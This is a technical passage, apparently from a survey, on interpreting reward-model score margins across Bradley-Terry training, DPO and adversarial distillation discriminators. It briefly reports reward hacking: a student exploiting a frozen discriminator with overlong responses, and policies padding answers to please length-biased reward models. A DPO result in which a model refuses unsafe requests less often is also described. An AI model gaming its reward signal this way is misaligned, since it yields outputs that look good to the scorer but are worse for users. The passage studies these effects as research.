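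Thies and colleagues illustrate the difference between weaker and stronger forms of calibration with a weather forecast that gives a 30% chance of rain on two kinds of day. It rains on 20% of one kind and 40% of the other, so the forecast is right on average but wrong for both kinds. A single Platt slope can't correct this kind of error, but fitting a separate slope for each kind of prompt can, if there are enough judged pairs of each.

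### Why margins change when the ranking doesn't

Long training is one reason margins grow too large. Once a model ranks every training pair correctly, scaling up its scores always lowers the training loss. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observed this growth in a reward model trained on graded preferences, with a loss that has the same property. Without regularisation, the scores of chosen responses kept rising during training and those of rejected responses kept falling, even on held-out pairs. When they added a penalty that limits the scale, the held-out scores settled between about 0 and 2 for chosen responses and between −1 and −2 for rejected ones.

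Widening margins on held-out pairs therefore don't by themselves show that a model is improving. Suppose people agree with a model's ranking 88% of the time, and its margins grow from 2 to 4 in absolute size while the ranking stays the same. The pair accuracy doesn't change, but the average held-out loss rises from 0.37 to 0.49 because each wrongly ranked pair now adds much more to the loss. If the held-out loss rises while accuracy stays flat, the margins are probably larger than the evidence supports.

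The margin also depends on how differently the network represents the two responses. For a score r = hW, the hidden state times the last layer's weights, the margin is

(h_good − h_bad)W.

The size of the margin can't exceed the length of W times the distance between the two hidden states. If W has length 0.5, the margin can be at most 5 for hidden states that are 10 apart, and at most 0.5 for hidden states that are 1 apart. A wrong character that breaks a program may hardly move the hidden state, so the margin can be small even though every programmer would reject the broken version.

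Training tends to reinforce this pattern. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, worked out the size of the update that each pair causes. For the last layer, it is

(1 − sigmoid(margin)) × distance between the hidden states.

The term in parentheses is the prediction error. It is large when the model ranks the pair wrongly and near zero when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. The distance also multiplies the update, even though it is unrelated to whether the ranking is right.

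The effect on the margin itself is stronger still. A plain gradient step moves W in the direction of h_good − h_bad, so the margin grows by the step size times the prediction error times the distance squared. At the same error, a pair with hidden states 10 apart gains 100 times as much margin from its own step as a pair with hidden states 1 apart. (This counts only the last layer. The rest of the network changes as well, and most training software rescales the steps, so the ratio will differ in practice.)

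Xie and colleagues checked the pattern by grouping pairs with nearly equal score differences. Within each group, updates to the whole network grew with the distance between the two responses' hidden states. Among the categories of the first RewardBench, the reasoning pairs had the closest hidden states and the smallest updates, probably because many of them contain two similar solutions, one of which has an error. They measured updates, not final margins, so the effect on margins is an inference, though a fairly direct one.

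Their remedy, NormBT, divides each pair's loss by the distance between its hidden states, relative to a running average. Across the four combinations of two base models and two datasets, accuracy rose by 3 to 8 percentage points on reasoning pairs and by 1.2 to 1.7 points on the overall average. Most of the newly correct pairs had a small distance, which supports their explanation because ordinary training gives those pairs the weakest updates.

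Shortcuts such as length can also widen or narrow a margin. Suppose a reward model adds half a point for every 100 words, and the content of the good response is worth 1 point more than that of the bad one. If the good response is 200 words longer, the margin is 2 and the predicted chance that it is preferred is 0.88. If it is 200 words shorter, the margin is 0 and the chance is 0.5, even though the difference in content is the same.

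Calibration tests may not reveal that a reward model favors longer answers. If the annotators also preferred them, the predicted probabilities may be accurate for pairs like those in the training data, but they can become inaccurate when a language model trained on the scores learns to pad its answers. A developer can check for this by comparing the average margin when the good response is longer with the average margin when it is shorter. Pairs of nearly equal length show how much of the margin remains without a length difference.

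### Larger margins for stronger preferences

Many annotators record which response they prefer and how much better it is. The ordinary loss does not use these ratings of how much better, but several training methods use them to control the margin.

Meta's Llama 2 (2023) made one version well known. Its reward model training subtracted a fixed number m from the margin before computing the loss:

loss = −log sigmoid(margin − m).

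In one of the settings Meta tried, m was 3 when annotators rated the chosen response significantly better, 2 for better, 1 for slightly better and 0 for negligibly better. A margin of 2 between the two scores then gives a loss of 0.13 on a pair rated negligibly better but 1.31 on a pair rated significantly better, so training pushes the scores of the second pair much further apart.

When the loss subtracts a term m from the margin, it fits people's choices with sigmoid(margin − m). If 88% of people would choose the good response in a pair with m = 3, the loss is lowest at a margin of 5, rather than the 2 it would be without m. Anyone who takes the plain sigmoid of 5 gets 0.99 and wrongly concludes that almost nobody would disagree, when 12% would.

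Another method uses soft labels. The developer picks a target probability for each rating, and training moves the predicted probability towards it. Afsharrad and colleagues give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as example targets. Since the predicted probability is the sigmoid of the margin, each target corresponds to one margin.

| Annotator's rating | m in the Llama 2 example | Soft-label target | Margin that meets the target |
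|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 3 | 0.95 | 2.9 |
| Better | 2 | 0.85 | 1.7 |
| Slightly better | 1 | 0.75 | 1.1 |
| Negligibly better | 0 | 0.65 | 0.6 |

A soft label gives every pair a finite best margin, so the scores can't keep growing on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. Subtracting m doesn't limit the scores this way, because a wider margin still lowers the loss. In both methods, the developer chooses the values of the soft labels or m by hand.

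Subtracting m has produced modest and uneven gains. The Llama 2 paper reported a small improvement, mainly on pairs with a clear difference. When Xie and colleagues tried the method on 80,000 pairs, average accuracy on RewardBench fell from 72.3% to 71.2% for one base model and from 75.2% to 74.2% for another. They suggest the model may have overfitted to noisy ratings. Label smoothing, which softens every target by the same amount, also lowered the average for both models.

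Afsharrad and colleagues avoid choosing the numbers by hand. Their method, a form of ordinal regression, learns a set of thresholds that divide the possible margins into seven levels, from "significantly worse" through "about equal" to "significantly better". Suppose the learned thresholds are ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3. A margin of 2 lies between 1.5 and 3, so it falls in the level "better". The model also predicts how often annotators would choose each level:

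| Annotators' verdict on the higher-scoring response | Predicted chance at a margin of 2 |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 26.9% |
| Better | 35.4% |
| Slightly better | 19.5% |
| About equal | 10.6% |
| Worse, to any degree | 7.6% |

Each figure is the difference between two sigmoids. For "better", it is sigmoid(3 − 2) − sigmoid(1.5 − 2), or 0.731 − 0.378. The total chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response is 81.8%, lower than the 88% given by the ordinary formula, because this model allows for ties.

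The penalty described earlier falls on these thresholds, and by limiting them it limits the scores as well.

On held-out pairs from HelpSteer3, a dataset with graded preferences, this method predicted the exact level about 55% of the time and came within one level about 85% of the time. Coming within one level is a lenient standard because a prediction of "about equal" counts as correct when the annotator slightly preferred either response. The method did worse on HelpSteer2, where 29.7% of its predictions were exact and 72.5% were within one level.

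The researchers also tested whether thresholds could be added to a finished reward model. They froze three models trained on the same ratings by other methods, then fitted thresholds to their margins. The best of these got 16.1% of levels exactly right on HelpSteer2, and the best result within one level was 48.7%. The models' margins evidently didn't contain enough information about preference strength for thresholds alone to recover it.

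The advantage is less clear for ranking pairs. Afsharrad and colleagues compared six training methods with three base models, two datasets and two benchmarks. Their main method had the highest average in 7 of the 12 combinations. In a separate comparison with ordinary Bradley-Terry training, it reduced errors on RewardBench from 433 to 282 and the average size of a wrong margin from 3.8 to 0.5. Fewer errors means better ranking, but the smaller margins are harder to interpret because the penalty also shrinks the scores. Dividing each model's average wrong margin by its average correct margin would make the comparison fairer.

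Learned thresholds adapt to how annotators use the scale. When the researchers shifted some or all labels by one level, average accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for clean labels.

### Larger margins for harder pairs

Some methods require a larger margin when the two responses are hard to tell apart. This is nearly the opposite of the Llama 2 approach, which uses a smaller margin for slight preferences, since similar responses often receive only a slight preference.

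Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *APLOT*, do this with optimal transport, a mathematical method for matching two groups at the lowest total cost. In each training batch, they match chosen responses to rejected ones, including responses to different prompts. The cost of a match is

0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × (1 − sigmoid(score difference)),

where similarity compares the two hidden states. A chosen and a rejected response with a similarity of 0.9 and a score difference of 0.2 have a cost of 0.68. If the similarity is 0.3 and the score difference is 3, the cost is only 0.17. The required margin for each pair is a weighted sum of the costs of its chosen response, with the weights taken from the matching. Training then subtracts this margin inside the sigmoid, as Llama 2 did with m. Because some of the score differences compare responses to different prompts, the required margins also depend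 on the prompt offsets.

The reported gains are large. With a 2-billion-parameter base model and 40,000 training pairs, accuracy was 73.8% on held-out pairs from the same source, compared with 68.8% for the ordinary loss, and 74.1% on RewardBench, compared with 64.5%. But Li and colleagues took the ordinary-loss figures from earlier work, so other differences in training may account for part of the gap.

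They also compared the methods after corrupting 20% of the labels in another training set. Average accuracy on three test sets was 72.4% with the ordinary loss, 74.0% with a fixed margin and 76.2% with their method. Most of the gain over the ordinary loss came from one test set, where accuracy rose by nearly 9 points, while on another it rose by 0.3 points.

The method also helped in reinforcement learning. A language model trained with the method's reward model averaged 58.6 on nine tasks, up from 55.7 before training. Training with Skywork, an existing reward model, resulted in an average of 56.9.

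*ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) instead requires larger margins where the model is already confident. It measures confidence by how much more probability the reward model's own language-model layer assigns to the text of the chosen response than to that of the rejected one. The paper reports a 13% improvement over the ordinary loss in ranking role-playing dialogues, but the method also adds new training data, so the margin may not explain the whole improvement.

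Comparing the size of margins between reward models trained with different losses is risky. One model may have wide margins because its training pairs had strong preferences, and another because its training pairs were difficult. Testing both on the same judged pairs and fitting a Platt slope to each puts their margins in the same unit.

### The margin in direct preference optimization

In DPO, which trains a language model directly on preference pairs, the implicit reward of a response is

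β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)),

where π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy from before training. The implicit reward measures how much more likely the response has become. It is zero for every response at the start. A positive value afterwards means that the response is more likely than it was, and a negative value means that it is less likely. Zero therefore has a definite meaning in DPO, but the meaning concerns likelihood and not quality.

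*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) defines the margin in DPO as the implicit reward of the good response minus that of the bad one. The loss is the usual negative log sigmoid of this margin. It decreases when the good response becomes more likely or the bad one less likely, and also when both become less likely but the bad one's probability drops by a larger factor. The table shows an invented example with β = 0.1.

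| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability of the good response | −100 | −110 |
| Log probability of the bad response | −100 | −150 |
| Implicit reward of the good response | 0 | −1 |
| Implicit reward of the bad response | 0 | −5 |
| Margin | 0 | 4 |
| Loss | 0.69 | 0.02 |

The good response is now e^10, or about 22,000, times less likely than before, and the lost probability has gone to responses outside the pair. The training log would still look excellent, because the margin is 4, the predicted preference for the good response is 98%, and the loss is almost zero. The loss does not measure whether the responses that gained probability are any good.

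This can happen because the two responses usually have much in common, such as words, facts or a general approach. An update that makes the bad response less likely therefore often makes the good one less likely too. In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this effect likelihood displacement and trace it to pairs with similar hidden representations. They also show that it can do harm, since training a model to prefer some refusals over others made it refuse unsafe requests less often. A developer using DPO should track the log probability of the good response as well as the margin.

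The size of a DPO margin also depends on β. A margin of 1 means that training has multiplied the odds of the good response against the bad one by e^10 (about 22,000) at β = 0.1, but only by e (about 2.7) at β = 1.

Chittepu and colleagues tried to make these margins reflect the strength of preferences without using ratings. An annotator looks at two preference pairs and decides which has the clearer winner. Training then pushes the margin of the stronger pair above that of the weaker one:

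loss = −log sigmoid(margin of stronger pair − margin of weaker pair).

The researchers hold the weaker pair's margin fixed during the update so that training can't lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. They also had to cap that margin because unbounded margins made the loss unstable.

They used simulated annotators, based on scores from language models, to test two ways of choosing which pairs to compare. The first made every pair the stronger one equally often. It had the best pair accuracy, about 8 percentage points above the nearest existing method, and even beat DPO training that used the true score gaps as required margins. The second compared random pairs, so pairs with strong preferences were the stronger one more often. Its accuracy was lower, but its margins correlated better with the true gaps.

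The two versions differed mainly in which pairs they ranked correctly. Equal turns improved accuracy on weak preferences but somewhat reduced it on strong ones. Random comparisons did the opposite and also led to better generated answers. Choosing a model by pair accuracy alone can therefore mean picking one that has less informative margins and leads to worse answers.

### Margins between the policy's own responses

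In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores responses that the language model (the policy) has just written. These may be much more alike than the good and bad responses in a test set. A reward model can have wide margins on the test pairs but still give almost the same score to everything the policy writes.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) proves that training is slow when the reward model's scores vary little across the responses the policy is likely to write, even if the reward model ranks those responses perfectly. A less accurate reward model with more varied scores can train the policy faster.

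Suppose the policy writes one of two responses to each prompt with equal probability. The push towards the higher-scoring response is a quarter of the difference between their scores. Reward model A always ranks the two correctly, but its scores differ by only 0.01, so the average push towards the better response is 0.0025. Reward model B ranks them correctly on only 80% of prompts, but its scores differ by 1. Its average push towards the better response is 0.25 × (0.8 − 0.2), or 0.15, which is 60 times as strong as model A's despite the mistakes.

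Multiplying all of A's scores by 100 would remove this disadvantage, so comparing two reward models makes sense only once their scores are on a common scale. Dividing each group of scores by its standard deviation, as many algorithms do, has a similar effect but also magnifies any noise in the scores.

The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. As Razin and colleagues point out, a reward model that gives varied scores to one language model's responses may give nearly uniform scores to another's, so no single reward model is best for training every policy. This may partly explain why some reward models with high scores on RewardBench 2 produced small gains when Malik and colleagues used them to train a Tulu model, though they did not test this explanation.

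A developer can check for the problem before starting reinforcement learning. The policy generates, say, 16 responses to each of several hundred prompts, and the reward model scores them. The standard deviation of the scores for each prompt shows how much the reward model distinguishes between the policy's own responses. If it is much smaller than the reward model's usual margins on judged pairs, those margins are a poor guide to how quickly the policy will learn. The check is worth repeating during training, because the policy's responses may become more alike.

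## Discriminators trained against a changing generator

Most developers freeze a reward model before reinforcement learning starts. In adversarial training, the discriminator keeps learning while the generator, the model that writes the outputs, learns from its scores. The discriminator's bad examples are the generator's outputs, which change as the generator learns, so a score or margin from step 100 may mean something different from the same number at step 1,000.

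### What the ideal score measures

For one prompt, let P(y) be the probability that the teacher writes output y, and Q(y) the probability that the student does. Each training pair has one output from each. For two outputs A and B, the pair has A from the teacher and B from the student with probability P(A)Q(B), and the reverse with probability P(B)Q(A). The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the predicted odds match these frequencies, so the ideal difference in score is

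r(A) − r(B) = log [P(A)Q(B) / (P(B)Q(A))] = log(P(A)/Q(A)) − log(P(B)/Q(B)).

One formula satisfies this for all pairs of outputs:

r(x, y) = log(P(y | x) / Q(y | x)) + c(x).

*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* proves this result, assuming that the teacher and the student both give every output nonzero probability. The term c(x) is the prompt offset, which the pairwise loss does not determine.

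A classifier's score can't be shifted by an arbitrary constant. If the classifier sees equal numbers of teacher and student outputs, the probability that y came from the teacher is P(y) / (P(y) + Q(y)), so the log odds are exactly log(P(y)/Q(y)). Here is an example with three possible outputs.

| | Output A | Output B | Output C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probability, P | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Student's probability, Q | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
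| P / Q | 3 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Ideal classifier score | 1.10 | 0 | −1.61 |
| Ideal pairwise score, with an offset of 4 | 5.10 | 4 | 2.39 |

A classifier score of zero means that the output is equally likely to come from either source. Which outputs score zero depends on the balance of the training data. With eight student outputs for every teacher output instead of one, every ideal score falls by log 8, or 2.08, and A's score becomes −0.98.

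Even with balanced data, a score of zero doesn't indicate how good an output is. B could be a wrong answer that both models give 30% of the time. A high score also doesn't mean that the teacher gives that answer often. If the teacher wrote a fourth output once in 100 attempts and the student wrote it once in 10,000, its score would be 4.6, far above A's.

In *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, Ma and Collins (2018) compared the two kinds of loss for models that predict a label, such as the next word, from an input. Their ranking loss extends the pairwise loss to several negative examples at once. They proved that two scoring functions make the same ranking predictions exactly when they differ by a function of the input alone. Ideal ranking data therefore determine everything about the scores except the prompt offset.

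They also show that classification can go wrong when a model isn't flexible enough to learn the right level for every input. In their example, the correct probabilities of two answers are 1/4 and 3/4 for one input, and 1/2 each for another. The model has two adjustable numbers, one for the score of the first answer to the first input and one shared by the other three scores. Training with the ranking loss gives the correct odds for the first input, 1 to 3. With the classification loss, the shared number has to represent 3/4, 1/2 and 1/2, so it ends up at their average, 7/12, and the odds for the first input come out as 3 to 7.

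Large networks may be flexible enough to avoid this problem. Ma and Collins trained neural language models of three sizes with 1,600 negatives per example and no extra regularisation, and classification gave better predictions than ranking at every size, though sometimes only slightly. So a fixed zero doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy, and finding the better loss for a given discriminator takes experiment.

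### The pairwise loss in image generation

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator to produce images and a discriminator to distinguish them from real ones. In the standard version, the discriminator is a classifier, and the sigmoid of its score estimates the probability that an image is real. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018), in *The relativistic discriminator*, proposed the pairwise form instead:

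sigmoid(C(real) − C(generated)),

where C is the raw score. The result estimates the probability that a given real image is more realistic than a randomly chosen generated one.

The argument for the relativistic formula is that half the images in each training batch are generated. Suppose the generator improves until real and generated images all score 5. The standard formula then gives every image a 99.3% chance of being real, even though half are generated. The relativistic formula gives 50%. But it would also give 50% if all the images scored −5, so the score of a single image no longer indicates whether it looks real.

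These GANs had no prompts, and training paired real and generated images at random. The loss therefore left a single constant undetermined for the whole discriminator, rather than one per prompt, so the scores of any two images at the same training step were still comparable.

The discriminator in a Wasserstein GAN, called a critic, maximises the difference between the average scores of real and generated images, with a limit on how steeply scores can change. In *Discriminating Against Unrealistic Interpolations in Generative Adversarial Networks*, Petzka, Kronvall and Sminchisescu (2022) point out that these scores aren't probabilities of being real. In one of their examples, a theoretically optimal critic gives its highest scores to points away from all the real data. The loss only involves scores of real and generated samples, so an output unlike any of them can get a high score by accident.

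### How Generative Adversarial Distillation works

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* brought this kind of training to language models with a method called Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD). The Microsoft Research team collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to about 200,000 prompts, then trained as follows.

1. In a warm-up pass through the data, the student learns to imitate the teacher's answers, and the discriminator learns to score those answers above the student's.
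2. The student writes eight responses to each prompt in a batch.
3. The discriminator scores the responses, and the software normalises the eight scores within each group.
4. A reinforcement learning update makes the responses with higher scores more likely.
5. The discriminator trains on eight pairs per prompt, each with the same teacher answer and one of the student's responses.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat for two more passes through the data, using only the teacher's stored answers.

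The Microsoft team tested the choice of loss with a 3-billion-parameter student. GPT-4o graded the results on held-out prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and on three other test sets.

| Training method | LMSYS-Chat | Average of the other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 47.5 | 46.2 |
| GAD with a cross-entropy (classification) loss | 47.9 | 46.4 |
| GAD with the pairwise loss | 48.9 | 47.9 |

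GAD lost most of its advantage over imitation when its discriminator was trained with a classification loss. The researchers attribute the difference to more stable training with the pairwise loss. Another possible explanation is that the classifier was trained to learn score levels relative to a fixed zero, which the student's update doesn't use because normalisation removes any constant shared by a group. This second explanation is a guess, and the comparison covers only one student model.

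They also tested a frozen discriminator. After the warm-up, they held the student fixed, trained the discriminator on its outputs for two passes, and then used it as an ordinary reward model. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting the discriminator with responses of up to 1,300 tokens, while the teacher's answers to the LMSYS-Chat test prompts averaged 329 tokens.

The density ratio explains why even an ideal discriminator would fail if it stayed frozen. In the example with three outputs, A has the highest score, so the student would maximise its reward by always writing A, although the teacher writes it only 60% of the time. A discriminator that keeps learning corrects this. Once the student writes A 90% of the time and B and C 5% each, the ideal scores become −0.41 for A, 1.79 for B and 0.69 for C, so the student gets more reward for writing B or C. A real discriminator's scores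 are also unreliable for very long responses if neither model wrote any during its training.

With continued updates, the Microsoft team saw no sign of this exploitation over thousands of steps. The 7-billion-parameter student's responses still grew somewhat longer, from an average of 345 tokens on LMSYS-Chat before distillation to 414 after GAD. The researchers considered both response length and GPT-4o's grades when choosing which version to report.

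### Why scores from different steps aren't comparable

Suppose the student in the example improves and now writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The ideal scores change even though the teacher stays the same.

| | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Student's average score | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier student | 1.10 | 0 | −1.61 | −0.59 | 1.08 |
| Later student | 0.18 | 0 | −0.69 | −0.05 | 0.09 |

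Output A is the same text at both steps, but its score falls from 1.10 to 0.18 because the student now writes it more often. A drop in a saved response's score therefore doesn't show that the response or the discriminator has become worse.

The student's average score, which rises towards zero in the table, is a reliable measure of progress only for an ideal classifier with balanced data. A pairwise discriminator adds an offset to every score, and the loss doesn't keep that offset constant between updates. If the offset drifted from 3 to −2, the student's average reward would fall from 2.4 to −2.0 even though the student had improved. The offset can also drift upwards, so a rising reward curve in GAD may reflect a better student, a drifting offset or both.

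The average margin does not depend on the offset. For an ideal discriminator, it equals KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P), the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, which is zero only when the teacher and the student produce each output with the same probability. For a real discriminator, the margin also depends on how well the discriminator has learned the current ratio and on the scale of its scores.

*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* addresses a problem with training a discriminator against a changing student. If the student briefly stops making some kind of mistake, fresh training pairs no longer include it, and the discriminator may not penalise it when it returns. The paper therefore draws half of each discriminator batch from a pool of comparisons spanning about the last 16 steps. The student still learns only from its newest responses.

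This changes what the score estimates, because Q becomes a mixture of current and recent student outputs. In the paper's example, the teacher produces two kinds of answer with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the current student produces them with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. A discriminator trained against only the current student would ideally score the two kinds 2.77 apart. If recent students produced each kind half the time, an equal mixture of current and recent outputs would have probabilities 0.35 and 0.65, and the ideal gap would shrink to 2.01, although each gap is correct for the data its discriminator was trained on.

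The researchers compared real discriminators trained with and without the pool by having them score the same responses, eight for each of 128 held-out prompts. The rank correlation between their scores within a prompt averaged 0.80. The two mostly agreed but ordered some responses differently, so no change of offset or scale could turn one set of scores into the other.

### What a wide margin can hide

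A wide score margin between the teacher's answers and the student's can mean that the student still has a lot to learn. It can also mean that the discriminator is relying on a superficial difference, such as a formatting habit, that has little to do with answer quality. Training may then saturate, meaning that the discriminator separates the two sources almost perfectly but its scores do little to help the student improve.

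*Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a given teacher score and a given average student score, the pairwise loss is lowest when all the student's responses to a prompt get the same score. Suppose the teacher's answer scores 2. If two student responses both score 0, the average loss is 0.13. If they score 1 and −1, the average margin is still 2, but the loss is 0.18. The student's update can use the scores to favour one response over the other only in the second case, where they differ.

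The proof allows for cases where scores don't collapse. If good student responses resemble the teacher's answers, the discriminator will tend to score them higher because it uses the same weights for both. This effect is weak when the two sources have little in common.

Cui and colleagues looked for narrow groups in a GAD run of 1,500 steps with a 3-billion-parameter student. They divided the standard deviation of the scores within each group of eight responses by the standard deviation of all scores at that step. The ratio was below 0.15 in about 8.5% of groups and below 0.25 in about 15%. These shares were nearly the same in the first 500 steps and the last 500. However, the overall standard deviation includes differences between prompts, so large prompt offsets would make groups look narrow even if the scores within them were informative.

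Their remedy adds a penalty that pushes each group's scores towards the spread of a bell curve. With it, fewer than 2% of groups fell below either cutoff, and all of those groups consisted of eight identical responses. Cui and colleagues also report better students. But the penalty also spreads out the scores of equally good responses, so a wide spread under this method does not by itself show that the discriminator can tell good responses from bad.

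A discriminator's accuracy can reveal little about whether the model it rewards is learning. In *TAD*, Zhu and Wang (2026) trained a robot-control model to put objects on a plate in simulation, with rewards from a discriminator that used a classification loss. The robot-control model began with a success rate of 26.2%. In an early run, the discriminator's accuracy approached 99.8% within a few steps, and the robot-control model ended at 25.4%. When they weakened the discriminator until its accuracy stayed around 70–80%, the success rate was still about 26%.

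A later version of the discriminator was about 78% accurate, and the student again made no progress at first. With the same discriminator design but a student learning rate 25 times as high, the success rate reached 68.8%. At the lower learning rate, even having the teacher score the student's actions directly had produced a success rate of only 28.1%. The student's settings were probably a large part of the problem, though Zhu and Wang changed several things between runs and tested only one task.

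A margin that stops growing doesn't show that the discriminator and the student have reached a balance, either. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2019) notes in *On Relativistic f-Divergences* that with this loss, margins tend to grow to around 2 or 3 and then level off because the gradient becomes so small. A plateau at that level may just mean that the discriminator can barely lower its loss any further on its training pairs.

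### Reading a margin near zero

In GAD, the student is supposed to become hard to distinguish from the teacher, so a shrinking margin looks like success. Jolicoeur-Martineau's 2019 paper supports this reading by proving that the best achievable value of the pairwise objective, measured from its value when all scores are equal, is a divergence, so it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. But the proof assumes the best possible discriminator, and a weak one can have a margin near zero even when the student is nothing like the teacher.

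A discriminator can be weak because it is too small, has had too little training or lacks the information it needs. The discriminator in *TAD* received only the positions of the robot's eight joints, not the location of the object, so a student could match the teacher's distribution of joint positions and still miss the object.

The discriminator can also fall behind the student. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* reports pair accuracy, but not margins, during training for one run of each method over 748 updates.

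| Discriminator's training pairs | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Lowest accuracy | Measurements below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current responses only (GAD) | 89.4% | 8.7 points | 41.4% | 6 |
| Half from the pool | 90.3% | 6.8 points | 46.1% | 1 |

The researchers measured accuracy on new student responses just before the discriminator learned from them. At the lowest point under GAD, the discriminator scored the student's response above the teacher's in about 59% of pairs. It is more likely that the student's latest update had led to responses the discriminator hadn't yet learned to score low than that the student had briefly overtaken GPT-5-Chat. Accuracy averaged near 90%, so the discriminator could usually still identify the teacher's answer. The steadier curve with the pool is consistent with the idea that older comparisons help, but the two discriminators were tested on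 different students' responses.

For a more stable test, the developer can save some student responses from early in training and, at each checkpoint, score them and the same teacher answers with the current discriminator. If the discriminator can no longer rank these pairs correctly, it may have become weaker. Pair accuracy is a better guide than the margin. In the three-output example, the ideal margin on the early pairs falls from 1.08 to 0.35 as the student improves, but the order of A, B and C stays the same, so the accuracy does too.

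If the student matched the teacher exactly, an ideal discriminator would give every output to a prompt the same score, including the early student's bad ones. A discriminator that fails the test on saved outputs could therefore be useless, or its student could be perfect, and the test alone can't distinguish these cases.

Training a discriminator from scratch can distinguish these cases. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) trains one to evaluate a finished student. The discriminator learns to label outputs as the teacher's or the student's, and if the two are indistinguishable, its accuracy on a balanced test set should be 50%. The test prompts have to be new and the same for both models, or the discriminator could succeed by recognising the prompts.

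The developer should train another discriminator in the same way on the early student's outputs, to confirm that the procedure can detect a difference when there is one. The accuracies below are invented.

| New discriminator's accuracy against the early student | Accuracy against the current student | Likely explanation for a margin near zero |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 93% | The original discriminator is weak or has fallen behind |
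| 95% | 51% | The student has become hard to distinguish from the teacher |
| 54% | 51% | The new discriminator is too weak to settle the question |

Even the middle result means only that this kind of discriminator, with this much data, found no difference. A stronger discriminator might find one. A student that is easy to identify may still give equally good answers in a different style.

Judging whether the answers are good requires tests that don't involve the discriminator. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, used GAD to train a 4-billion-parameter student on mathematics problems. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose only from 24.2% to 27.5%. With their own method, in which the teacher model writes a checklist for each problem and grades the student's answers against it, accuracy reached 65.0%. They were testing a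 rival to their own method, which, unlike GAD, consults the teacher throughout training. Still, the result shows that learning from a discriminator can leave a student far short of what it could achieve on problems with checkable answers.

Judges of open-ended answers differ in how strictly they grade. In the persistent-negatives experiments, three language models graded the same GAD student's answers to LMSYS-Chat prompts at 49.1, 39.6 and 44.6, on a scale where 50 means parity with a reference answer. All three still preferred the students trained with the pool, for both student models and on all four test sets. A developer can use one judge's grades to compare two checkpoints on the same prompts, but a grade of 49 from a single judge doesn't prove that the student nearly matches the reference answers.

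## Ways to give scores a fixed zero and unit

Comparisons between responses to the same prompt can't fix the zero of a reward model's scores, and they fix the unit only when the labels are noisy enough. To make a single score interpretable, a developer has to tie it to an anchor outside the pair, such as a text of known quality, a set of reference responses or a rating scale. Some methods add the anchor to a finished reward model by shifting or converting its scores. Others change the training data or the loss.

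To compare the conversions, suppose a response to prompt C scores 3.1 and a response to prompt D scores −1.4. The developer has also scored 20 reference responses to each prompt, written by the starting language model. Their scores average 1.6 for C and −2.6 for D.

### One shift for all prompts

The simplest method is to subtract the average score of some reference texts from every score. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) did this so that human-written summaries averaged zero. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) did the same with answers written by annotators.

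In the example, the 40 references average −0.5, so the shift raises the two scores to 3.6 and −0.9. Zero is now the average score of the reference texts across all prompts. The shift preserves every ranking, margin and difference between prompts, but it also leaves the prompt offsets in place. The response to D is still below zero, although it scores 1.2 points higher than the average reference for D.

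Dividing by the standard deviation of the reference scores also fixes the unit. This is useful when a developer changes reward models but wants to keep the same KL penalty.

### Subtracting each prompt's reference score

Reference centering, which Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested on HelpSteer, removes the prompt offsets by subtracting the average score of the reference responses to the same prompt. The centered scores are 1.5 for C and 1.2 for D, where zero is the average reference score for each prompt.

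With a single reference response, the unit also has a clear meaning. If the model is well calibrated, the sigmoid of the centered score is the chance that people prefer the response to that reference. This doesn't hold when scores are centered on the average of several references. Suppose a response scores 2 and two references score 4 and −4. The references average 0, so the centered score is 2, and its sigmoid is 88%. But the response has a 12% chance of beating the first reference and a 99.8% chance of beating the second, or 56% on average.

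Centering discards the average level of each prompt's scores, which turned out to be useful information on HelpSteer.

The references also cost computing time. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, found a way to avoid sampling them for every new prompt. They sampled 64 responses to each training prompt and computed the mean and standard deviation of the scores. They then trained one model to predict the mean from the prompt and another to predict the standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, these two numbers give any percentile:

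percentile score = mean + s × standard deviation,

where s is about 0.7 for the 75th percentile and 1.04 for the 85th. For a predicted mean of 1.6 and standard deviation of 1.2, the 85th percentile is 2.85. Any error in the predicted mean becomes a new prompt offset, so the method depends on how predictable the prompt averages are.

### The log-sigmoid transform

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues then converted the centered score into

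u = log sigmoid(score − reference score).

The score u is the natural log of the predicted probability that people prefer the response to the reference. It is always negative, equals about −0.69 when the probability is one half, and approaches zero as the probability approaches one.

| Score minus reference score | Predicted chance of beating the reference | u | Increase in u from the row above |
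|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | −4.02 | |
| −2 | 0.12 | −2.13 | 1.89 |
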